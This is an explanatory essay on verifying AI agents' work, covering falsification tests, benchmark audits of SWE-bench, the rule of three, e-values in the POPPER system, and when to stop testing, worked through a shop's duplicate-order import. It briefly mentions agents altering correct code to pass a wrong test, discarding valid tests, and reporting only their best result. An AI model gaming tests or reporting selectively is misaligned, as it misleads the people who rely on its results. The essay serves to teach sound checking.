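The same methods can help with work that is not code, although the software studies above did not test this. Suppose an agent summarises a 40-page contract. A reader who checks each sentence of the summary against the contract may find every one accurate and still not notice that the summary omits the cancellation fee. Like the owner who tries only duplicates, she is checking only cases the agent chose. To find omissions, she can list the contract's most important terms before reading the summary, then check whether it covers them. She still needs to check the summary's sentences against the contract, because looking for omissions won't show whether those sentences are accurate.

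She can also use planted faults to test a reviewer. If she puts ten wrong figures into a copy of the summary and the reviewer finds six, a clean report from that reviewer is only moderate evidence that the original is correct. Real errors may be harder to find than planted ones, especially errors of understanding.

Suppose an agent analyses sales data and reports that customers who received a reminder email spent £4 more than those who did not. An analyst can randomly reassign the "received" labels among the customers, rerun the analysis, and repeat this 1,000 times. Any difference between the groups after shuffling is due to chance or to a fault in the analysis. If 300 of the shuffled datasets also show a difference of £4 or more, the original result is weak evidence that the email worked.

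The analyst must rerun the whole procedure on the shuffled data, including any search for an interesting result. An agent might test 20 separate groups of customers and report the best result. If the tests were independent and each had a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Repeating only the successful test on the shuffled data would hide this problem.

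A placebo check can show whether the people who received the email were already better customers, which shuffling can't. It applies the same analysis to something the email could not have affected, such as spending in the month before it went out. If the recipients spent £4 more in that month too, the email probably did not cause the difference. Finding no difference in that month doesn't rule out a cause that appeared later, such as a discount that only the recipients received.

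The analyst should also check that the analysis can find a real effect. She can take a shuffled dataset, add £4 to the spending of everyone now labelled as a recipient, and see whether the analysis reports a difference of about £4. An analysis that fails this test can't support a claim that an email had no effect.

Checking a citation means opening the source and reading it, because finding its title in a search shows only that the source exists. Suppose a report cites a company's annual accounts for the claim that its sales rose by 12 per cent. The reader should find the figure in the accounts and read enough around it to see whether it refers to the whole company or one region. Checking citations this way exposes invented sources and claims that go further than the evidence. It does not show whether the source itself is right or whether better sources contradict it.

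### When the test is wrong

Tests can contain mistakes too. *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (2026) reports that most failures of model-written bug reproduction tests came from poor test code or missing knowledge of the software, rather than complicated logic. An agent that trusts a wrong test may damage correct code to make the test pass. *TDD-Agent* (2026) reports that under 10 per cent of its system's failures came from the agent either doing this or discarding a valid test because wrong code failed it.

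Even tests that experts have reviewed can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 software repairs, each of which three experts had reviewed before its release in 2024. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company describes an audit of 138 of them that its o3 model did not consistently solve. At least six engineers examined each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent:

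- In 35.5 per cent, the tests insisted on details that a correct repair did not need. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name the task never mentioned.
- In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description did not ask for. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1 per cent had various other problems.

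The audit covered problems that a model often failed, so it was likely to find many bad tests. It found flaws in 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems (about 16 per cent), but there may be more among the problems it did not examine.

A pass on a flawed test can also mislead. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter missing from the task description. The model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes, so the pass was evidence of what it had seen in training as well as of its skill.

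OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of its 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human judgement identified 200 broken tasks, and a review by engineers identified 249. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had first flagged, so they could not find problems in the rest. A separate audit, described in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged between 15 and 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable.

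Some of the broken tests in SWE-bench Pro were too easy, so incomplete repairs could pass them. The engineers most often chose this as the main problem for 9.4 per cent of all tasks, compared with 4.1 per cent in the automated review.

Kaddour and colleagues used tasks from SWE-bench Pro to show that AI reviewers were overconfident, so the audit weakens their evidence, but it's unlikely to overturn their result. Suppose 30 of their 100 tasks were broken and the tests had wrongly rejected every patch for those tasks. The true success rates would then be 65 per cent for GPT-5.2-Codex, 52 for Gemini 3 Pro and 57 for Claude Opus 4.5. The ordinary reviewers' average estimates would still be too high, at 73, 77 and 61 per cent.

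A test that fails on the old code can still be too strict. The benchmarks' tests were meant to fail before the developers' repair and pass after it, yet many rejected other correct repairs. To find this mistake, a tester needs to run the test on correct work that someone did differently. For example, a test might require the import's log to contain "3 duplicates dropped". It would fail on the original import and pass on one correct repair, but reject an equally good repair that logged "removed 3 repeated orders".

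## Trying to break a claim step by step, and deciding when to stop

A shop owner who knows how to build good tests still has to decide which to run first, how to treat the results and when she has done enough. She can follow seven steps:

1. Write down the exact claim.
2. List other explanations of the evidence so far.
3. For each one, name a result that would show the claim to be false.
4. Run first the test most likely to expose an error that matters.
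5. Record each result before interpreting it.
6. After a repair, run every test again.
7. Report the tests, the failures and the gaps.

### The procedure on the duplicate orders

The agent reported that the import now drops duplicates. The owner writes a more specific version: "The import drops a row if an earlier row in the same file has the same customer and order number, and it keeps every other row." To write "in the same file," she has to decide whether the claim covers an order that appears in both March's file and April's. She leaves such repeats out of the claim and makes a note to mention them in her report. She also decides that a space after an order number is not part of the number.

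The evidence so far is that the import dropped three duplicates. Suppose each one came directly after the order it repeated. A correct import would drop all three, but so would several faulty ones. For each fault the owner thinks of, she writes a test file of two or three rows and notes the result that would refute the claim. She also guesses how likely the fault is and how much it would cost her in a month. A lost order costs her £20 in profit, and an extra parcel costs £10.

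| Possible fault | Test file | Result that would refute the claim | Chance × monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares only customers | Ada's order 101, Ada's order 102 | Order 102 is missing | 15% × £3,000 = £450 |
| Compares each row only with the row before it | Ada's 101, Ben's 205, Ada's 101 | Ada's order is there twice | 10% × £500 = £50 |
| Treats a stray space as part of the number | Ada's 101, Ada's 101 with a space | Ada's order is there twice | 20% × £50 = £10 |
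| Compares only order numbers | Ada's 101, Ben's 101 | Ben's order is missing | 5% × £200 = £10 |

She adds two more tests. One repeats the agent's demonstration with a new duplicate. The other runs last month's file of 1,000 rows and compares the number of dropped rows with the 50 duplicates she counts in a spreadsheet.

The stray space is the most likely fault on her list, but it would do little harm. She starts with Ada's two orders because the fault that test checks for has the largest expected loss.

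This first test reveals the fault. Before thinking about why, the owner writes down "Ada's order 102 is not in the database", with the time and the version of the program. Then she checks whether the test itself is wrong. She opens the file and finds both rows, but when she searches the database by hand, she finds only order 101. The import dropped an order it should have kept, so the claim is false.

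She runs the other tests before sending the work back, because they take only a few minutes and the agent can use a full list of failures. The agent then changes the import to compare both customer and order number, and she runs all six tests again. One that passed before now fails, so the agent makes a second repair.

| Test | Agent's first version | After one repair | After two repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
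| Returning customer's new order | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Duplicate two rows later | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Duplicate with a stray space | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Two customers with the same order number | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Ordinary duplicate | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Last month's file (50 duplicates) | Fails: drops 200 rows | Fails: drops 45 rows | Passes: drops 50 rows |

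The first version passed the test with the stray space only because it dropped every later row from a customer it had already seen. The repaired version no longer did this, so it failed that test. If the owner had rerun only the two tests that failed at first, she might have missed the new fault. A spreadsheet that also treats the space as part of the number would have counted 45 duplicates, and both tests would have passed.

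Three tests passed on every version, so she checks that they can fail. The shop's original import, which kept every row, fails the two tests with duplicates. It passes the third test, which has two customers, so she has the agent make a broken copy that compares only order numbers, and that copy fails the test.

Her report gives the claim, the six tests with their expected results, and the failures on the first two versions. It also lists what she did not test: orders that appear in two months' files, stray characters other than spaces, files much longer than 1,000 rows, and an import that stops halfway. A reader can see that the final passes came after two repairs, and can decide whether any of the gaps matter.

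### Where the steps come from

The advice to list several explanations goes back to the geologist T. C. Chamberlin. His paper *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses*, first published in *Science* in 1890, warned that a researcher with a single theory develops a "parental affection" for it. Someone with several theories has less reason to protect any one of them. More than one may also be right. SERC, a science-education centre at Carleton College, gives the example of the Great Lakes, which streams, glaciers and movements of the Earth's crust probably all helped form. An import can likewise have two faults, so a checker who finds one should keep the other explanations on her list.

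Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, combined Chamberlin's method with experiments that rule hypotheses out. A scientist lists alternative hypotheses, designs and runs an experiment whose possible results would each exclude at least one, and repeats the process with those that remain. Platt describes the blackboards of Francis Crick and Sydney Brenner in Cambridge, which had the newest result on the top line. Below it were two or three explanations, or a list of what the experimenter might have done wrong, and then the experiments that could decide between them. The owner followed the same sequence when she wrote down that order 102 was missing before she asked whether her test was at fault.

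Platt also recommends asking anyone who proposes a theory, "what experiment could disprove your hypothesis?" Anyone who describes an experiment should be asked which hypothesis it disproves. The agent's three duplicates disproved very little beyond the idea that the import still kept everything.

Platt believed that molecular biology and high-energy physics had advanced faster than other fields because their scientists worked this way. His evidence was a series of success stories. *The Weakness of Strong Inference* (2001) argues that he never showed the more successful sciences used the method more often. *Is strong inference really superior to simple inference?* (McDonald, 1992) reviews an experiment in which people who ran strong tests were much less likely to get near the truth than people who ran simple tests of a false hypothesis.

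The third step resembles preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypothesis and planned analysis before they see the data. Readers can then compare the plan with the finished paper and see whether the researchers changed the question to suit the answer. If an analyst tries 20 groups of customers and reports only the best one, a published plan will reveal the other 19. Preregistration mainly prevents people from changing their standard after they see the result. An owner who has written "50" in advance cannot look at 200 dropped rows and decide that 200 seems reasonable. Preregistration doesn't make a test harder to pass, though, since a researcher can preregister a weak one.

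Takahara and Mizoguchi built a similar safeguard into their research agents' log. An agent can add entries to the log but not remove them. Evidence insufficient to pass a validation check stays in the log but does not change the probability of the hypothesis. A reader can therefore find results that the agent would otherwise have left out of its final report.

### When advice to disconfirm does not help

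In experiments, simply telling people to look for disconfirming evidence has often had disappointing results. *When Falsification Fails*, by Garavan, Doherty and Mynatt, describes one such experiment, which Mynatt, Doherty and Tweney published in 1978. Participants explored an artificial universe on a computer and had to discover its laws of motion by firing particles from any place in any direction. The universe had nine screens and 27 objects of different shapes, sizes and brightness, and two thirds of the objects had invisible boundaries that deflected the particles. Half of the participants first received long instructions on strong inference and the logic of falsification.

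Most participants tried to confirm their hypotheses anyway. The few who readily gave up a hypothesis when the evidence contradicted it were further from the laws at the end than at the start. They may have done badly for other reasons, since nobody assigned them to behave that way. But Mynatt and his colleagues suggested that people may be unable to find regularities in a complex world without a theory to guide them, even if it is wrong.

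Garavan and colleagues tried again with a larger universe and 20 students of science and mathematics. Those told to think of several hypotheses and try to falsify them did significantly worse than those without such instructions. The sample was small, but the result agrees with earlier work on Wason's number game. Tweney, Doherty and colleagues (1980) ran three experiments with the ordinary rule before they tried the version with two rules. Instructions to disconfirm changed which triples people tried but did not help them find the rule. Giving the instructions later, once people had a firm hypothesis, made no difference. Teaching people Platt's method of multiple hypotheses made them do worse.

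Results with a card game were better. The dissertation *Factors That Affect Confirmation Bias and Success in a Hypothesis Testing Task* (1989) reports two experiments. In the first, players found significantly more rules when told both to disconfirm and to generate several hypotheses, but not when given only one of those instructions. Having a partner whose job was to disprove the player's ideas also significantly increased the number of rules found. In the second experiment, the instruction to disconfirm was enough by itself. Partners more than doubled the rate of discovery in both experiments, apparently because they played more informative cards and perhaps because they made players less sure of themselves.

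Timing may explain some of these differences. Garavan and colleagues describe a 1993 study by Kevin Dunbar in which 20 participants had to work out how certain genes control others. Their training had led them to expect that one gene switches another on, but in fact it held the other back. Thirteen still believed at the end that it switched the other gene on. Those who found the right answer had made it their goal to explain the results that didn't fit. More people succeeded in a second experiment, in which they could first find a gene that did switch others on. Tweney had already suggested something similar in 1989, based on the artificial universe. He proposed that people should seek confirmation while they are forming a theory and disconfirmation once they have one. Garavan and colleagues tried to test this by giving some of their students extra information about the universe, but few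 paid attention to it, so the idea remains a conjecture.

If it is right, the advice to disconfirm suits a checker better than it suited most of these participants, who had to discover an unknown rule. The shop owner wrote the rule herself and only needs to find one row that the import treats wrongly. An agent in the middle of a repair is closer to the participants' position, because it needs a theory of the fault before it can test one. The procedure also requires a particular file and a particular result, which is more definite than a general effort to disprove. None of these experiments tested the whole procedure, though, and the evidence for its parts comes from puzzles as well as software.

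### How much thirty passes allow

The twice-repaired import passes all six tests, but it could still go wrong on some other row. To estimate how often, the owner can draw rows at random from the shop's files and check whether the import treated each one correctly. If it treats a share p of all rows wrongly, then n independent draws will all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. She wants the largest p that she can't reasonably rule out after n passes. She can rule out a value of p if it would produce n passes less than 5 per cent of the time, so the limit is where

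(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if n independent random trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence.

| Passes, with no failure | Exact limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
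| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

So 30 passes in a row are still consistent with a failure rate of about 10 per cent, and three passes rule out very little. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons for samples above 30. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a certain complication can say only that its rate is probably below 5 per cent.

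"95 per cent confidence" describes the method, not this particular import. If the true failure rate were 10 per cent or more, 30 random checks would all pass at most 4 per cent of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 4 per cent chance that the rate is that high, because that chance also depends on how good such imports usually are.

This bound does not apply to hand-picked tests. If the owner had tried 30 duplicates on the agent's first version, all 30 would have passed, and the owner would have concluded from the rule that its error rate was below 10 per cent. That version actually mishandled 150 of the 1,000 rows in last month's file, or 15 per cent. If the owner had instead tested 30 rows drawn at random from the whole file, the chance of seeing no failures would have been 0.8 per cent.

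Hand-picked tests can still be much better at finding a particular fault, as Ada's second order was. The owner needs them to look for the faults she can imagine, and she needs random tests to estimate how common other faults could be at most.

The bound applies only to cases like those in the sample. Rows from a quiet month may not resemble those from December, and 3,000 files from a test generator limit the failure rate only for files that generator would produce. Thirty runs of one test are not 30 independent trials. After a repair, the count restarts at zero because the earlier passes belonged to a different program. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such limits exaggerates the risk. If three parts of a program each have a limit of 10 per cent, the combined limit of 30 per cent is far more cautious than the original 5 per cent standard intended.

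### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

Most checkers don't fix the number of tests in advance but decide after each result whether to run another. This can raise the rate of false passes, as it did for the checker who reran a test after each failure and stopped at the first pass. Statisticians have a method that lets testers stop at any time and still control the error rate.

It works like a series of bets. Suppose the checker starts with £1 and, before each run, bets half her money that the work will pass, at odds that would be fair if the work were wrong. If wrong work passes one time in five, as in that example, a winning bet returns five times the stake. A pass then turns £1 into £3 (50p kept and £2.50 returned), and a failure leaves her with 50p. If the work is wrong, a run turns £1 into an average of 0.2 × £3 + 0.8 × £0.50 = £1. She therefore can't expect to profit from wrong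 work, and the chance that it ever turns her £1 into £20 is at most one in 20, however long she continues.

She can now accept the work as soon as she holds £20, and if the work is wrong, she has at most a 5 per cent chance of accepting it. Three passes in a row bring her to £27. If one run fails, she needs four passes, which bring her to £40.50. A checker who sees two failures and then a pass holds 75p, so he can't accept the work yet. He can rerun the test as often as he likes, but each failure reduces the amount he holds.

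The £3 and the 50p are examples of e-values, numbers that can't be negative and that average at most 1 if the work is wrong. Multiplying the e-values of successive tests gives the total evidence. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built this method into POPPER, a system of language-model agents that tests scientific hypotheses. One agent designs a test, seeing only the names and descriptions of the available data tables. A second model checks that the test is relevant. Another agent then analyses the data and reports a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect. The system turns each p-value into an e-value:

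e = κ × p^(κ−1), where κ is a number between 0 and 1

In one example, POPPER tested whether a gene called ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a signalling protein of the immune system. The published figures match κ = 0.5, so e = 0.5/√p. The first test gave p = 1.0, an e-value of 0.5. The second gave p = 0.0088, which multiplied the combined e-value by 5.3, to 2.67. The third produced no p-value, but the later result implies that it counted as another 0.5. The fourth gave p = 0.00047 and raised the combined e-value to 30.78. This exceeded 10, the threshold for an error rate of 10 per cent, so POPPER stopped and accepted the hypothesis.

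POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis, here that the gene has no such effect, rather than the scientist's own claim. Its guarantee therefore covers the risk of passing a false claim. Failing to reach the threshold doesn't show that the claim is false.

Huang and colleagues tried the system on hypotheses from published research and on two sets of claims about genes. For the false hypotheses, they shuffled the columns of the data so that no real relationship remained. Every variant in the table had a target error rate of 10 per cent.

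| | Published research, six fields | Genes and interleukin-2 | Genes and interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| False hypotheses accepted by POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| The same without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| The same with an older way of combining p-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |
| True hypotheses accepted by POPPER | 63.8% | 58.0% | 59.1% |

POPPER stayed close to its target but missed around 40 per cent of the true hypotheses. Nine biologists and bioinformaticians who did the interleukin-2 task had similar error rates, and POPPER was 9.7 times faster. Nine people are too few to show that POPPER and human experts are equally accurate.

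The mathematical guarantee holds only if the p-values are valid and the tests are relevant, and both depend on the model. These results came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, the system accepted 78 per cent of the false hypotheses about interleukin-2. Huang and colleagues found that the most common causes of POPPER's failures were misread p-values (36 per cent) and ineffective tests (28 per cent). False hypotheses are also easier to reject in shuffled data, because shuffling removes misleading patterns. In real data, a gene can be more active alongside a protein without regulating it.

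An independent comparison gave mixed results in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Yu, Feng and colleagues adapted POPPER to run falsification tests on an agent's current hypothesis before the agent submitted it. The agents had to discover the law behind a simulated chemical reaction. Compared with a simple loop of reasoning and experiments, the tests raised accuracy from 64 to 75 per cent for one model, lowered it from 88 to 70 for another, and made little difference for a third (69 and 68). On a set of altered physical laws, the tests raised accuracy by about seven points for each of the first two models and left the third unchanged. The agent in this version learned only whether each test passed or failed, so the comparison is evidence about falsification tests, not e-values.

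Yu and colleagues' own system did better than the POPPER version on the main accuracy measure for all three models on both tasks. Their system keeps a record of rival hypotheses, notes which results support or contradict each one, and makes the agent review the whole record before its final answer. With one model, the agent noticed contrary evidence but kept its belief in 9.5 per cent of runs, compared with 15.7 per cent with the simple loop. The system has several parts, so the record of rivals may explain only some of the improvement.

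### The price of one more test

Error rates alone cannot tell the owner when to stop, because an error may cost her a few pence or her business. Another test is worth its price if

q × d × L > c

Here q is the chance that the work still has a fault that matters, d is the chance that the test would expose it, L is the loss she avoids by finding it now, and c is the cost of the test, including time spent on false alarms.

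For the test with Ada's two orders, q was 15 per cent, d was 100 per cent and L was £3,000, so the expected saving was £450. The test took five minutes, which cost £2.50 if her time is worth £30 an hour.

After the second repair and six passes, suppose she puts the chance of another serious fault at 2 per cent. She could check 300 random rows by hand against the payment company's records. This would take five hours (£150) and expose perhaps three quarters of such faults. The expected saving is 0.02 × 0.75 × £3,000, or £45, so the check isn't worth £150. It would be worth it if a fault could cost her more than £10,000, as it might if she sold medicines. She might instead have a program compare the records for £5. Even if that exposed only half of such faults, it would save £30 on average. She should stop when no test she can think of saves more than it costs.

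She should use her best estimate of q in this calculation, not a cautious limit. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper 95 per cent limits can backfire in decisions. After 30 random checks with no failures, the rule of three gives a limit of 10 per cent. But someone who initially treated every failure rate as equally likely would now expect a rate of 1/(30 + 2), or about 3 per cent. Using the limit would make the expected loss look three times as large and justify tests that aren't worth running. The estimate also depends on the starting assumption, and another common neutral one gives 1.6 per cent, so it is better to start from real knowledge, such as records of the agent's past repairs.

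Confirmation bias can also affect the estimate of q. An owner who feels sure that the import works will put q near zero, and then no test will seem worthwhile. She can guard against this by calculating the q at which a test just pays for itself. For Ada's two-order test, this is £2.50/£3,000, or 0.08 per cent. Skipping it would make sense only if she were more than 99.9 per cent sure that the import doesn't lose returning customers' orders, and three dropped duplicates aren't enough evidence for that.

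A quick positive check is enough when a missed error would do little harm and be easy to notice and undo. If an agent writes a script to rename copies of a user's holiday photos, the user can just look at a few of the new names. Even a 10 per cent chance of an error that would cost £5 justifies spending only 50p on testing. A quick check is also enough when it would reveal almost any likely fault, as when the only question is whether a program starts.

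The owner needs fewer tests if she limits the damage an error can do. If the import saves each dropped row in a separate file and she reads that file every morning, she can fix a wrongly dropped order in a few minutes rather than lose a customer over it.
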